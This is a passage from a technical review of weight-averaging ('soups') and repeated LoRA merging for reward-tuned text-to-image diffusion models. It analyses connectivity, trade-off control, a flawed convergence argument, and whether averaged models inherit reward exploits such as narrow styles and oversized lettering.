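A shared start helps only while the experts stay close enough. Learning rate and training length affect the distance between them most directly. With an Adam-family optimizer, which Chen and colleagues used, one update usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, so doubling either the learning rate or the number of updates roughly doubles how far a parameter can move.

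The only direct test of training length comes from other tasks. Rame and colleagues doubled the training of their experts, from two to four passes through the data for news summaries and from six to twelve for image captions. Interpolating the experts' weights still gave good trade-offs, and they concluded that the only condition is that the experts share their starting weights. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Biggs and colleagues' two Stable Diffusion models also shared their starting weights, but after full pretraining their average produced noise, so there must be a limit between a doubled fine-tuning run and a full pretraining run.

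Chen and colleagues trained their PickScore expert for more than three times as many steps on Stable Diffusion as on FLUX, and PickScore falls below the chord over a wider range of shares on Stable Diffusion. This is what one would expect if longer training moved the experts further apart, but the two set-ups differ in several other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

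The effect of LoRA rank is less clear. A low rank limits how many directions a layer can change in, but not how far it can move in each, so it doesn't by itself keep experts close. Rame and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models with more trainable parameters may be easier to combine, because the experts' changes are more likely to be orthogonal and so interfere less. That would favour higher ranks. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the rank or the learning rate on either generator, so their results don't show the effect of either.

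Developers should also use the same optimizer for every expert. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* proves that, in narrow networks, different optimizers can settle in separate low-loss regions with a barrier between them. Image generators are wide networks, so the result may not apply to them, but using the same optimizer takes no extra effort.

The rewards also affect the distance between the experts. In Rame and colleagues' captioning experiments, soups had a larger advantage over joint training when the two rewards were similar. Joint training did better when one reward was METEOR, a caption score, because training on it lowered the other scores. The researchers suggest that opposed rewards may either drive the weights further apart, which could break linear connectivity, or depend on different parameters, which raises M and means another model could outperform every soup by a larger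 margin. The second effect would reduce a soup's advantage even if the soup passed the chord test on both rewards.

### Models that rely on different cues

Classifiers provided the first clear evidence that starting from the same pretrained model doesn't guarantee a linear connection between fine-tuned models. Juneja and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned many text classifiers from one pretrained language model and found that they fell into groups. Models within a group were linearly connected, but some pairs from different groups had large barriers between them. On test sentences designed to reveal their strategies, one group relied mainly on which words appeared, while another used sentence structure. Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that could use either an object's shape or an irrelevant cue, and argued that models without a linear connection use different mechanisms to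 make predictions. *AlphaWiSE* cites Juneja and colleagues' work as a reason to measure the barrier instead of assuming that a shared checkpoint removes it.

Barriers can appear even between a fine-tuned model and its starting point. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) interpolated between the original CLIP model and each of nine fine-tuned versions, and tested the results on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. Interpolation greatly improved accuracy for some versions but failed for others.

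In Chen and colleagues' data, experts for object counts, lettering and general appeal have no clear barriers between them, so experts can evidently learn different goals without developing conflicting mechanisms. An expert that learns to spell, for example, can leave the base model's way of placing objects largely intact. A barrier seems more likely between two experts that raise the same reward in incompatible ways, such as when one raises PickScore by following the prompt more closely and the other by changing the style of every picture. Training several experts on the same reward with different random seeds, then averaging them in pairs, would test this.

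Connectivity on one score also doesn't imply connectivity on another. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) interpolated between a vision-language model and a copy fine-tuned to predict which of two images people prefer. Accuracy on preferences followed a concave curve, as linear mode connectivity would predict, but accuracy on questions about what the images contain did not show the same connectivity. That model judges images rather than generating them, but diffusion models that pass the chord test on their training rewards could also lack connectivity on other scores.

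Image soups have mostly passed the chord test on metrics that none of their experts were trained on. Chen and colleagues tested their equal three-expert soups on VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, on MPS, which predicts human preferences, and on VILA. The FLUX soup passes on all three. The Stable Diffusion soup passes on VQAScore and MPS but scores 6.194 on VILA, below the chord's 6.290. Of that soup's three parents, the PickScore expert has by far the highest VILA score, so this shortfall may have the same cause as the soup's shortfall on PickScore.

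### What is known about diffusion models directly

No one appears to have published the denoising loss along the straight line between the weights of two reward-tuned diffusion models. The evidence for linear mode connectivity between such models comes from the reward scores of generated images and from experiments on other kinds of networks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the closest measurement in *Linear Combination of Saved Checkpoints Makes Consistency and Diffusion Models Better*. They took three checkpoints from a single training run and measured FID across the plane through them. Many combinations produced better images than the checkpoints did. They then used an evolutionary search to choose the coefficients for a larger set of checkpoints, and the resulting diffusion model needed 9 sampling steps instead of 15 for the same quality. Most diffusion models already keep a running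 average of their weights during training. But checkpoints from one run share a training objective and much of their history, whereas reward experts share only their starting point.

Developers have also begun to average experts on larger generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained adapters for FLUX.2-dev with different combinations of rewards and averaged their "LoRA deltas", which suggests that they averaged the products BA. On the Arena leaderboard, where users vote between images without knowing which model made them, their final model scored 1,202 and the base model 1,133, a difference that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The result makes a severe barrier between those experts unlikely, but it doesn't show how much the averaging contributed, because the gain comes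 from the whole training recipe, including a new preference reward and penalties for known exploits.

A direct test would take little compute. A developer could run both experts and their soup on a fixed set of noisy images and prompts, then compare the soup's predictions with the λ-weighted average of the experts' predictions. Repeating this at eleven values of λ and several noise levels would show where the approximation fails. Running the same test on checkpoints saved during training would show how far the experts can move before the approximation fails.

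## Averaging repeatedly during training

Experts that train only briefly stay close together, so averaging them causes little error. A developer can average early, restart every expert from the average, and repeat. Chen and colleagues call their version MapReduce LoRA, after a pattern in distributed computing where many machines each do part of a job ("map") and a final step combines their results ("reduce").

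### The algorithm

The developer picks a number of rounds K and a share μᵢ for each reward, equal by default. Each round has five steps:

1. Freeze the current model and attach a fresh LoRA adapter for each reward. The adapters start at zero.
2. Train each adapter on its own reward with Flow-GRPO. The KL penalty measures the distance from a reference model, which in the first round is the original base model.
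3. Average the adapters, using the shares μᵢ.
4. Add the average to the frozen weights, which gives a new base model.
5. Reset the adapters to zero and make the new base model the KL reference.

Stopping after one round gives the one-shot soup. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Chen and colleagues ran four rounds. They trained each expert for up to 4,500 steps in the first round, described earlier, and for 900 to 1,400 steps in each later round.

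Adding the average to the base after each round also lets the total change have a higher rank than a single LoRA adapter allows. If the developer averages the products BA, three rank-32 adapters give an update of rank up to 96, and four rounds give a total change of rank up to 384.

### What resetting the reference does

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows how far the resets let the model drift. Suppose that all experts have the same β and reach their optimum, and that averaging weights gives exactly the geometric mean of their distributions. With r̄ for the share-weighted average of the rewards, the first round turns the base distribution p₀ into p₀ · exp(r̄/β), up to normalisation. The second round starts from that distribution, uses it as the reference, and multiplies it by the same factor again. After K rounds the result is

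p_K ∝ p₀ · exp(K · r̄/β)

Joint training on r̄ with a penalty of β/K would reach the same distribution. With three equally weighted rewards, averaging leaves each reward with a third of its expert's strength after one round, but repetition raises this to full strength after three rounds and four thirds after four. However, the penalty limits only how far the model moves in each round, and nothing in the algorithm limits its total distance from the original model.

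If the developer kept the original reference throughout, each expert would have the same optimum in every round, so the ideal average would always be the one-shot soup. In practice, experts stop training before they reach their optimum, so repeated averaging might still help. Chen and colleagues report no run with a fixed reference, so it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from the resets.

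### Results after later merges

The table gives the scores of equal-share averages after one, three and four merges.

| Merges | SD 3.5 M: GenEval | PickScore | OCR | FLUX: GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 22.276 | 0.805 | 0.77 | 22.503 | 0.868 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 22.554 | 0.908 | 0.88 | 22.740 | 0.941 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 22.552 | 0.923 | 0.89 | 22.951 | 0.957 |

After four merges, the Stable Diffusion model had 88% of the first GenEval expert's gain, 49% of the PickScore expert's and 97% of the OCR expert's. On FLUX the figures were 96%, 61% and 96%. Object position, the one-shot soup's worst skill, improved from 43% to 81% on Stable Diffusion and from 31% to 81% on FLUX. PickScore was still the weakest of the three rewards, and the fourth merge didn't raise it on Stable Diffusion.

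Repeated merging also compares well with joint training, which had about the same total number of steps. On FLUX, it beat both joint models on all three rewards, though only narrowly on GenEval and OCR. On Stable Diffusion, the mixed-data joint model stayed slightly ahead on GenEval and OCR but far behind on PickScore. On the earlier scale from 0 (base model) to 100 (expert), repeated merging averages 77.8 and the joint model 70.8. These results support averaging more strongly than the one-shot results did, but the joint run probably lacked two of the merged model's advantages, the reference resets and the higher total rank.

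For video, three merges brought HunyuanVideo to 4.81 on visual quality and 1.81 on motion quality, above the dedicated experts' 4.37 and 1.66. But the experts trained for about 200 steps each, and repeated merging used 440 steps on visual quality and 455 on motion, so an expert trained for as long might have done equally well.

Chen and colleagues then added VQAScore and MPS as training rewards on Stable Diffusion. Over three merges, all five rewards improved: GenEval by 22%, PickScore by 3%, OCR by 44%, VQAScore by 6% and MPS by 7%. They see no diminishing returns, but reaching similar levels took 1.66 times as many steps as with three rewards. That ratio is very close to 5/3, as expected if averaging now scales each expert's change by a fifth instead of a third. If the 1.66 refers to the steps for each reward, the total number of training steps is about 2.8 times as high, because there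 are also five experts to train instead of three.

### Repetition with a fixed budget

Comparing one merge with four overstates the benefit of repetition, because four merges also involve roughly twice as much total training for Stable Diffusion and more than three times as much for FLUX.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test that changed only the number of merges and kept the total number of steps fixed. Ten merges beat one by 11.84% on GenEval, 1.56% on PickScore and 10.72% on OCR. Ten beat four by only 1.12%, 0.57% and 0.03%, so going from one merge to four gave nearly all the benefit on GenEval and OCR. The 1.56% gain on PickScore is about 0.35 points, or 22% of the PickScore expert's gain over the base model.

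These figures imply that merging four times beats merging once by about 10.6%, 1.0% and 10.7% with the same amount of training. In the main results, where the later merges had extra training, the differences were 13.9%, 1.2% and 14.7%. If the two experiments are comparable, about three quarters of the improvement comes from merging more often and the rest from the extra training.

The schedule helps partly because training on a single reward has diminishing returns. The first GenEval expert on Stable Diffusion needed 4,100 steps to reach 0.93. In the next two rounds, the GenEval experts reached 0.92 in 1,200 and 1,000 steps. The other experts started from models that were already better at GenEval and kept much of that ability. The OCR expert's GenEval score rose from 0.68 in the first round to 0.74 and then 0.78. Improving the weakest expert improves the average, even if the strongest expert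 stays the same.

Short rounds also make the averaging more accurate. The error grows with the square of the distance between the experts, so splitting a long round into ten equal parts reduces the error in each part to a hundredth of the original and the total error to a tenth.

The fixed-budget test doesn't isolate either effect, because every additional merge also resets the KL reference. In the ideal formula, ten merges correspond to a tenth of the original KL penalty. A fair control would train the experts separately, resetting each expert's reference to its own current weights ten times, and average the experts once at the end.

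### Does repetition reach the joint optimum?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that repeated merging converges to the best model for the average reward. Let fᵢ(θ) be reward i as a function of the weights, and let F be the average of all n rewards. They model one round of training as a proximal step, which raises the reward while penalising distance from the current weights θᵏ:

θᵢᵏ = the θ that maximises fᵢ(θ) − ‖θ − θᵏ‖²/(2η)

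A larger η allows a longer step. The next model θᵏ⁺¹ is the average of the θᵢᵏ.

The argument makes two assumptions about the region that training passes through. The rewards must be L-smooth, which means that their gradients change by at most L times the distance moved. F must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ c · (F* − F(θ)), for some constant c > 0

Here F* is the maximum of F. The condition means that the gradient can be zero only at the maximum, so there are no lower peaks where training could get stuck. For η up to 1/L, Chen and colleagues conclude that the iteration stops exactly where ∇F = 0 and that the gap between F and F* shrinks by a constant factor in every round.

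That conclusion is wrong even in a very simple case. Take a model with one weight and the rewards

f₁ = −½(θ − 1)² and f₂ = −(9/2)(θ + 1)²

The first reward peaks at θ = 1. The second peaks at θ = −1 and is nine times as steep. Setting the sum of their gradients to zero gives −(θ − 1) − 9(θ + 1) = 0, so the joint optimum is θ = −0.8. A one-shot soup of fully trained experts averages the two peaks, which gives θ = 0.

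With η = 0.1, one round of training moves the first expert to (θᵏ + 0.1)/1.1 and the second to (θᵏ − 0.9)/1.9. Starting from 0, the averages after the first four rounds are −0.19, −0.33, −0.43 and −0.50, and they converge to −0.68. The example meets every condition, since L is 9 and η is below 1/9, but the averages do not reach −0.8.

This happens because each expert's step equals η times the gradient of its reward at the point where the expert ends up. The average stops moving when these gradients cancel, but they are evaluated at θ₁ and θ₂, not at the shared model. A steep reward's gradient shrinks considerably during the step, so that reward influences the average less than it should. In the example, the second reward counts 5.2 times as much as the first instead of nine times.

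Pathak and Wainwright (2020) had already proved this in *FedSplit* for federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies. Their analysis covers the same averaged proximal steps, and also experts that take several ordinary gradient steps between averages. In both cases, the resting point generally differs from the optimum of the summed objective unless all the objectives share an optimum.

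Smaller steps reduce the error but slow down progress. With η = 0.01 the example settles at −0.79 but takes 49 rounds to cover 90% of the distance, compared with 7 at η = 0.1. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2021) shows that shrinking the step size from round to round removes the error in the convex case, which for rewards means functions with a single peak region. The step sizes have to shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as 1/k does in round k. A running average of the models then converges to the true optimum. In the paper's convex experiments, shrinking steps were slower than a fixed step but ended at better solutions. If every expert instead trains to its own optimum in every round, repeated averaging only gives the average of those optima, which is 0 in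 the example.

This advice may not carry over to image generators. When Malekmohammadi and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, larger steps gave the best results. Large networks also have many weight settings that score well on a given objective, so an expert can find a good one near the current average. Some settings may suit several rewards at once, which would be close to the exception in Pathak and Wainwright's result. GenEval and OCR look like such a pair, since the merged models perform nearly as well as both experts, while PickScore is less compatible with them.

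The error also affects the reward less than the weights. In the example, the average reward is −2.5 at the one-shot soup, −0.94 where repeated averaging converges and −0.90 at the joint optimum, so repetition closes 98% of the gap between the one-shot soup and the joint optimum. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) reports a similar result in simulations, where federated training missed the optimum but still estimated the true model with low error.

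Two other parts of the argument are weak. Chen and colleagues justify their assumptions by noting that a diffusion model's output distribution changes smoothly with its weights, but smoothness doesn't imply the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Elsewhere they suggest that their merged models may lie in different basins for different rewards. The target F also contains no penalty for moving away from the original model, so a method that converged to its maximum would produce the highest rewards the network can reach, whether or not people like the images.

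### What happens to control

With repeated merging the user can still vary λ in the last merge, but the earlier merges have already fixed part of the trade-off. If the first K − 1 merges use equal shares and the penalties are equal, the ideal formula gives reward i a share of

((K − 1)/n + λᵢ)/K

in the final preference. For three rewards and one merge, this share can be anything from 0% to 100%. With four merges it lies between 25% and 50%, and with ten between 30% and 40%.

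The measured scores show the same narrowing. The table gives the lowest and highest scores that a user of the Stable Diffusion model can reach by varying λ at each merge.

| Merge | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68–0.93 | 21.80–23.36 | 0.66–0.93 |
| 2 | 0.74–0.92 | 21.99–23.21 | 0.79–0.95 |
| 3 | 0.78–0.92 | 22.13–23.24 | 0.85–0.95 |

The ranges shrink mainly because their lowest scores rise, so most users lose little. With a share of 0.8 for the PickScore expert and 0.1 for each of the others, GenEval rises from 0.77 in the first merge to 0.83 in the third and OCR from 0.746 to 0.875, while PickScore falls only from 23.090 to 23.080. The first PickScore expert scored 23.359, higher than any later Stable Diffusion model, so it is better only for a user who cares about almost nothing but PickScore.

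A longer last round can widen the range again. On FLUX, the PickScore range was 1.40 points at the second merge and 1.79 at the third, after the PickScore expert's training had gone from 600 steps to 1,550. The developer can also use unequal shares in the early merges, but must choose them before training and train again for each new choice, as with joint training.

### Reward-specific tokens

Chen and colleagues give users more control over the finished model with Reward-aware Token Embedding (RaTE), which adds artificial words, called tokens, to the prompt. Each reward has its own token, and they train the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) to imitate an expert.

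For each training prompt, the base model with an expert's adapter attached generates an image. The method adds noise to this image and gives it to the base model without the adapter, along with the prompt and the token. Training adjusts the token's embedding until the base model's predicted velocity points towards the expert's image. Everything else stays frozen. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has three text encoders, so each token consists of three embeddings. Training them takes about 16% as much compute as the repeated merging.

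On the original Stable Diffusion model, the GenEval token raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.76, the PickScore token raised PickScore from 21.784 to 22.052, and the OCR token raised OCR from 0.601 to 0.623. These gains are 32%, 17% and 7% of the corresponding experts' gains. Spelling seems hard to teach through a prompt, perhaps because it requires precise changes to small shapes.

Tokens also interfere with each other. When a prompt contains all three, the first one has most of the effect. The GenEval score is 0.75 or 0.76 with the GenEval token first, and 0.72 or 0.74 with it last. Repeating a token hardly makes it stronger. GenEval stops rising at 0.78 with two copies, and PickScore is highest with one. The tokens therefore work more like switches than like λ, which a user can set to any value.

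Adding the tokens to the model after four merges raised GenEval from 0.90 to 0.92, PickScore from 22.552 to 22.777 and OCR from 0.923 to 0.936. These gains may come from different prompts, since the repetition test used a separate token for each metric. If so, no single image would benefit from all three.

Token control was much less stable on FLUX. Chen and colleagues attribute this to FLUX processing text and image tokens as one sequence, so that a changed embedding disturbs both in every layer. They describe Stable Diffusion as using separate cross-attention for the text, but that fits older versions better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in which text and image tokens also attend to each other. A more likely cause is that many of FLUX's layers apply the same weights to both kinds of token, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium keeps separate weights for each.

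### Other schedules and learned coefficients

No one else appears to have published a method that averages reward-tuned image generators in rounds. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) is similar in that it also spreads a fixed budget over several short rounds, each starting from the previous average. However, it trains every expert on a mixture of all the objectives, with more weight on the expert's own, because experts trained on a single objective drifted too far apart to merge. Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier trials to pick the next one, then chooses each expert's share of the average. For image rewards, such mixtures might help with PickScore, where single-reward experts leave the largest gap.

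*OptIMerge* (2026) merges two diffusion models tuned for different tasks by learning a separate coefficient between 0 and 1 for every weight. It trains these coefficients by minimising the denoising loss on examples from both tasks. According to Rame and colleagues' quadratic analysis, this flexibility is needed when the two rewards depend on different parameters. But a low denoising loss only means that the model reproduces the example images well. To merge reward experts this way, a developer would need high-scoring images as examples or would have to optimise the rewards directly. The learned coefficients also fit one particular mixture of examples, so the user can no longer choose λ freely.

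The best coefficients can also differ between prompts. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) found this with language models tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness, where a harmless request benefits from a larger coefficient for the helpfulness expert. Similarly, an OCR expert is of little use for an image prompt that doesn't call for lettering, but both the one-shot soup and repeated merging give that expert the same coefficient for every prompt.

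If the experts' rewards hardly conflict, a single average with fixed shares may be enough. Ban and colleagues merged two FLUX.2-dev adapters once, at 0.5 each, after training both on nearly the same combination of rewards. An AI judge preferred the two adapters' images to the base model's 64.2% and 63.5% of the time, and the merged model's images 66.0% of the time. Averaging two checkpoints from one of the runs gave 64.4%, so the difference between the two training recipes seems to have helped. With PickScore as the preference reward, the merged model won 62.6% of comparisons and its parents won 58.1% and 57.1%. In human votes on the Arena leaderboard, one parent scored 1,190 and the merged model scored 1,202, a difference smaller than the 13-point margin of error on the merged model's score.

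## Whether the averaged model keeps its parents' exploits

Most of the evidence for soups consists of automatic scores, which exploits can inflate. An exploit learned by one parent can fade in the soup because that parent contributes only part of the averaged weights. The other parent can also suppress it, if that parent's reward gives low scores to images that show the exploit. If both parents have learned the exploit, it can survive at full strength.

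Suppression would make soups safer than their parents. Fading is not a benefit of combining experts, because a developer can weaken an exploit just by using less of the expert that has it.

### What the geometric mean predicts

In the idealised account, averaging weights gives the geometric mean of the parents' image distributions. To apply this to an exploit, divide the possible images for a prompt into those that show it and those that don't. Assume that training changes how often each group occurs but not which images occur within it. If a share p of an expert's images show the exploit, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds in a soup of two experts are

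odds(λ) = odds₁^λ · odds₂^(1−λ)

Suppose the exploit appears in 90% of the first expert's images (odds of 9) and 1% of the second expert's (odds of 1/99), the same rate as in the base model. The odds in an equal-weight soup are then √(9 × 1/99) = 0.30, or about 23% of images. Picking one of the two experts at random for each image would give 45.5%.

| First expert's share λ | Second expert at 1% | Second expert at 0.1% | Second expert at 90% |
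|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 59% | 90% |

If fine-tuning has reduced the second expert's exploit rate to 0.1%, the rate in an equal-weight soup falls to 9%, still nine times the base model's. For the soup to return to the base rate of 1%, the second expert would have to show the exploit in only about one image in 88,000.

Training is unlikely to push it that low, because a policy gradient learns only from images that the model generates. Chen and colleagues used groups of 24 images per prompt. An exploit that occurs in 1% of images appears in about 21% of such groups, usually only once. Even if the second reward gives the exploit a very low score, the expert trained on that reward has few examples to learn from.

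Averaging the first expert with the base model also gives 23%, so a second expert that does not use the exploit has the same effect on it as the base model.

Fading can still be useful, since exploits and real improvements need not fade equally. In the example, training multiplied the exploit's odds by 891. Suppose a useful feature already appears in 30% of the base model's images and receives the same extra reward, so its odds also rise 891-fold. The expert then shows the feature in 99.7% of images and the equal soup in 93%. The soup keeps 90% of the improvement but only 25% of the increase in the exploit. Averaging, like shrinking the single expert, therefore removes most of an exploit that the base model almost never produces, with little loss of features that it produces often.

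The prediction for a shared exploit assumes both experts' exploit images look alike. If one expert tints every picture orange and the other tints every picture blue, few tinted images are likely under both. This overlap can be measured by summing √(q₁q₂) over the exploit images, where q₁ and q₂ are an image's probabilities within each expert's exploit group. If the overlap is 0.2 instead of 1, the predicted exploit rate in an equal soup drops from 90% to 64%.

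Loss of variety needs a separate calculation, because no single image shows it. Suppose some visual property has the same mean in three experts, but a variance of 0.1 in one that has collapsed and 1 in the other two. The average of the three variances is 0.70. The geometric mean of the distributions has a variance of only 0.25, and a deterministic sampler that follows the averaged gradients ends with a variance of 0.46. A collapsed expert therefore reduces the averaged model's variety by more than its one-third share.

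### Held-out scores of experts and soups

Chen and colleagues describe exploits in two of their experts. The PickScore expert moved towards a narrow, high-scoring style, and the OCR expert made lettering larger and more prominent whether or not it suited the picture. Large letters are presumably easier for text-recognition software to read, and the OCR reward doesn't measure how the lettering looks.

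They don't count how often either exploit appears, so the numerical evidence comes from three held-out scores. The table shows these scores on PartiPrompts, a general prompt set.

| Model | SD 3.5 M: VQAScore | MPS | VILA | FLUX: VQAScore | MPS | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.861 | 11.68 | 6.034 | 0.830 | 12.37 | 6.629 |
| GenEval expert | 0.879 | 11.81 | 6.101 | 0.854 | 12.45 | 6.661 |
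| PickScore expert | 0.880 | 12.66 | 6.755 | 0.875 | 12.76 | 5.514 |
| OCR expert | 0.863 | 11.75 | 6.014 | 0.841 | 12.32 | 6.591 |
| Equal-share soup | 0.875 | 12.13 | 6.194 | 0.862 | 12.73 | 6.650 |
| Joint training, mixed data | 0.881 | 12.00 | 6.113 | 0.834 | 12.36 | 6.513 |
| Joint training, mixed data and rewards | 0.860 | 11.71 | 6.014 | 0.840 | 12.41 | 6.534 |
| Four merges | 0.885 | 12.25 | 6.266 | 0.875 | 12.95 | 6.572 |

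On FLUX, the PickScore expert, trained without a KL penalty, scored 5.514 on VILA, down from the base model's 6.629. The equal soup averages this expert equally with two others, yet it scores 6.650, slightly above the base model and well above the parents' average of 6.255. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the PickScore expert raised the VILA score, so there was no drop for the soup to inherit.

The evidence that a soup can avoid the harm seen in a parent therefore rests on one held-out score of one expert. That low VILA score may not reflect worse images, since the same expert has the highest VQAScore and MPS of the three FLUX experts. Its images may be more appealing but in a style that VILA scores low. Or the images may be worse, and MPS may be too similar to PickScore to reveal it, since both predict human preferences.

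The held-out scores are also poorly suited to detecting the two exploits that Chen and colleagues describe. Most PartiPrompts don't ask for lettering, so oversized letters would hardly affect the averages. All three scores can miss a narrow style, because each is computed from one image at a time. Liu and colleagues' PickScore expert lost variety while its quality scores held up, and the same could be true of the Stable Diffusion expert here despite its high VILA score.

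### Does dilution explain the recovery?

The FLUX soup keeps only about a third of the PickScore gain, so its VILA score may have recovered merely because the model moved back towards the base model. Whether that move is enough to explain the recovery depends on how VILA changes with the strength of the expert.

If the PickScore expert's loss in VILA score were proportional to its strength, it would score 6.257 at one-third strength. If the loss grew with the square of strength, it would score 6.505. The soup scores higher than both, and the other two experts can't account for much of the difference, since they changed the VILA score by only +0.032 and −0.038 at full strength.

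However, VILA may rise before it falls. The PickScore expert on Stable Diffusion was trained with a KL penalty and raised VILA by 0.72, which suggests that moderate PickScore training improves this score. Suppose, for illustration, that the FLUX expert changes VILA by 0.66s − 1.775s² at strength s. This curve matches the expert's 5.514 at full strength and gives 6.65 at one third. With this curve, dilution alone could explain the whole recovery.

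The MPS scores fit this reading. The FLUX soup has 32% of the PickScore expert's gain on PickScore but 92% of its gain on MPS, although the other two experts hardly changed MPS. On Stable Diffusion, where a penalty constrained the expert, the figures are much closer, at 31% and 46%. Most of the MPS gain seems to come early on the path from the base model to the FLUX expert, and the rest of the path mainly raises PickScore. A weakened version of that expert might therefore score well on MPS without any contribution from the GenEval or OCR experts.

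Chen and colleagues don't report the necessary control, which is the PickScore expert alone with its weight change multiplied by one third. No one else appears to have compared an averaged model made from reward-tuned image generators with a single expert whose weight change is scaled down by the same factor as in the average.

There is indirect evidence that shrinking helps, since it worked better against overfitting than the alternatives that Clark and colleagues tried. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) interprets shrinking as a penalty on distance from the base weights. If θ* is the expert, the weights that minimise

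‖θ − θ*‖² + α‖θ − θ₀‖²

are θ₀ + (θ* − θ₀)/(1 + α). A third of an expert's change thus corresponds to α = 2. Putting that expert in an equal three-way soup applies the same penalty to its own change, then adds a third of each of the other two changes. The paper calls this form of regularisation indiscriminate, and indeed the factor 1/(1 + α) weakens every weight change equally, whether it supports an exploit or a real improvement.

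### Soups against joint training

On FLUX, the soup beats both joint models on all three held-out scores. The joint models score lower on VILA than the base model, even though their PickScore gains were tiny. On Stable Diffusion, the soup scores higher than the mixed-data model on MPS and VILA and slightly lower on VQAScore. These results may mean that averaging protects against exploits better than joint training does.

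The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the models reached different scores on the training rewards. On FLUX, the mixed-data model had more training and scored much higher than the soup on GenEval and OCR. The soup could have better held-out scores simply because it was less optimized for the rewards.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports results that make it important to compare models at matched rewards. Joint training on several rewards made exploits milder and delayed them, but shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training. Runs with and without a KL penalty had similar exploits once they reached comparable rewards, and the paper concluded that the penalty mainly changes how long optimisation takes.

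That last finding conflicts with Liu and colleagues' GenEval experiment, in which two experts reached the same reward but the one trained without a penalty had much worse image quality. The effect of the penalty may depend on the reward or on how far training goes. A fair comparison should therefore match both the rewards and the penalties.

### Whether repeated merging removes exploits

Chen and colleagues claim that repeated merging mitigates the narrow style and the oversized lettering. Their evidence is a set of sample images comparing the methods side by side. They report no exploit counts or human ratings, and readers can't tell how typical the chosen images are.

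The held-out scores offer some evidence that merging reduces the exploits. After four merges, the FLUX model kept 61% of the PickScore expert's gain but only 5% of its loss on VILA. The illustrative dilution curve predicts a VILA score of about 6.38 at 61% strength, while the model scored 6.572. However, that curve is only a guess. The true one might stay flat until near full strength, in which case an early checkpoint of the PickScore expert with the same PickScore might have scored just as well on VILA.

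In the idealised account, repeated rounds bring exploits back. With three experts and equal shares, an exploit that only one expert has learned appears in 9% of images after the first merge, but returns to 90% after three rounds and reaches 99% after four. An exploit that all the experts share appears in 90% of images after one merge and close to 100% after two.

Repeated merging also lets experts learn to suppress an exploit, which a one-shot soup does not. After the first merge, every expert starts from a model that shows the exploit in 9% of its images, so about 89% of groups of 24 images contain at least one example, compared with 21% at the start. An expert whose reward gives the exploit a low score can then learn to avoid it. Joint training also allows this, because all the rewards score images from one model as its exploits develop.

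A higher held-out score doesn't always mean better images. When Chen and colleagues added reward-specific tokens to the merged Stable Diffusion model, VILA rose from 6.266 to 7.238, far above any expert's score, while VQAScore fell from 0.885 to 0.877. The pictures may be more beautiful, or the tokens may produce a style that inflates VILA.

### Exploits that both parents share

Averaging offers no protection if the rewards encourage the same exploit. PickScore, HPS and the LAION aesthetic predictor may share exploits, since all three are built on CLIP.

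Saturated colour and added detail are the best-documented candidates for exploits that survive averaging. Clark and colleagues found that HPSv2 generally led to more colourful and less photorealistic images. Saturation and detail both increased in their mixtures of PickScore and HPSv2 adapters, though the adapters' combined strength may account for some of that. Their joint model for PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score also sometimes produced detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple style, so none of the three rewards prevented this.

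Rewards built on CLIP don't necessarily share the same exploits, though. When Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on HPS, its aesthetic score rose but its PickScore didn't rise consistently. Clark and colleagues found that the three rewards led to quite different-looking images.

Hong and colleagues' test, which pairs sound images with defective ones, gives more direct evidence of shared blind spots. The result for HPS is indistinguishable from chance, while a result as lopsided as the aesthetic predictor's would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. They didn't test PickScore. Two picture-quality scores that aren't built on CLIP showed the same weakness. DeQA was right 51% of the time and MANIQA 39%.

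A reward that scores defective images higher pushes its expert towards them, and two such rewards can create a shared exploit in the soup. A reward that scores defective and clean images the same neither encourages nor suppresses defects. In this test, HPS seems to score them the same, while the aesthetic predictor may score defective images slightly higher.

Training can make defects common even when the reward neither favors nor penalizes them. Hong and colleagues saw misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Such failures appeared in models trained on HPS, on an object-detector reward, on a reward from a fine-tuned vision-language model, and on HPS and the detector reward together. The last model was trained jointly on both rewards rather than made by averaging weights, but an average of two models trained separately on those rewards would have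 no better source of information about defects.

The same experiments contain the best evidence for suppression. HPS gives higher scores to busy scenes and the detector to plain ones, so each reward works against the other's exploit. GPT-4o rated the realism of images from the larger Janus-Pro model. Training on either reward alone lowered the score from the base model's 0.547, to 0.475 with HPS and 0.517 with the detector, but training on both raised it slightly, to 0.570. It is not yet known whether averaging the weights of two diffusion experts would have the same effect.

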